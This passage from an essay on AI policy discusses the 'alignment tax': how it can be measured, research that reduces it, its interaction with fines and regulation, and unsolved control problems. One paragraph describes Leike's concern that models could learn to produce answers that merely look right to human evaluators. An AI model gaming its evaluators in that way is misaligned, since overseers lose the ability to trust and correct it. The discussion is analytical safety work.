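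Leike divides the alignment tax into lost performance, development costs and delay before release. He suggests measuring lost performance by how much extra computing a model needs to make up for it. If an aligned model has to write two answers and keep the better one to match its unaligned version, it uses twice the computing, a tax of 100%. If it has to write four answers for only one task in ten, the tax is 30%.

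Leike roughly guessed that developing InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. The work took about nine months the first time, and OpenAI later cut that to about three by reusing data and software. The work got faster because the company gained experience, without any change in the law.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, distinguishes two ways to deal with the alignment tax. Companies and governments can be willing to accept it, or researchers can reduce it. *Current work in AI alignment* (Christiano, 2020) discusses reducing it by designing algorithms that are easier to align and by finding ways to align existing ones without losing performance.

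Technical and political approaches can substitute for each other. In the example of two rival companies, a safeguard cost a company 3 plus 2 in lost sales and saved it 1, so the company would add it only if it expected a penalty above 4. If research halved the cost and the lost sales, an expected penalty above 1.5 would be enough. With inspectors who catch one breach in ten, the necessary fine would fall from 40 to 15, which legislators might find much easier to pass. If the cost and lost sales together fell below 1, the company would add the safeguard without any penalty.

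*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers are more likely to adopt safety methods that are simple to add and do little damage to a model's other abilities. Its method adds artificial documents to the ordinary training data, so a developer needs no new algorithm. The effect on general abilities appeared marginal.

Other researchers are trying to limit how much safety training weakens reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes earlier findings that safety training can make these models reason less well. One proposed remedy is to protect the parameters that matter most for reasoning while training the rest. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) instead selects training examples of moderate difficulty and rewards the model for results that software can verify.

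Making a model safer may not have to reduce its performance. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of research on testing language models, concludes that the evidence supports measuring safety and usefulness together rather than assuming that one must reduce the other. But a developer may have to accept some of this loss again after each upgrade, because further training on reasoning can make a model less safe.

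### What a low tax cannot do

In 1984 only one American driver in seven wore a seat belt, even though wearing one is free and protects the wearer. Low cost helps most when a company can build a safeguard into its product and turn it on for everyone. Even then, a free and perfectly accurate filter against fake nudes would drive away customers who wanted them. Better engineering cannot remove this cost, because the company loses those sales by preventing the harm. Since the victims are usually not its customers, the company may need a legal reason to accept the loss.

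A company can also neglect a safeguard it has every reason to want, as Anthropic did when nobody checked that its hacking tests were closed. If a safeguard imposes little burden, companies have no temptation to skip it, but someone still has to verify that it is in place.

### Problems that legislation cannot solve

Some technical problems have no solution yet, at any price. A parliament can order developers to keep a very capable AI system under control, but they can't comply if nobody knows how. In that case, a lack of research may be a bigger obstacle than a lack of political will.

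The training behind InstructGPT relies on people judging a model's answers, but Leike argued that models will eventually do work that people struggle to evaluate. A model could then learn to produce answers that look right, and improving the old training process would not solve the problem. He expected developers to need AI systems to help with the judging, but the tools to do this well were still under development.

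The AI Security Institute's warning to the British prime minister suggests that the problem is still unsolved. A law requiring companies to use the best available technique would not make that technique good enough.

This argument is convincing for future systems. It explains less about Grok's images or Anthropic's test networks, where companies left known precautions unused.

Politics also remains important when research is lacking. Until a reliable alignment method exists, the alignment tax is close to LessWrong's maximum, and the only safe choice is not to build or release the system. That requires far more political will than adding a cheap filter, because companies and countries would have to give up the whole product. Leike expected a pause to be a very difficult coordination problem if alignment research fell behind.

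Alignment research itself needs resources. Leike argued that using AI systems to do this research could be worth the cost even if the systems were very inefficient. Suppose the research for a new model normally required computing worth 1% of the model's development cost. If aligning the systems that did the research added a tax of 1,000%, the computing would cost 11% of the development cost instead. That would be expensive but possible for a large company, as long as the tax did not grow with every new model.

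He also considered a single, permanent solution to alignment. Success would then depend on whether people could raise enough money to find it before it was too late. Governments could provide some of that money, or require developers to spend a share of their budgets on the problem. They could also slow the development of more capable models to give researchers longer. Weinberg had hoped that technology would allow time for social change, but in this case researchers would need political action to give them time to develop the technology.
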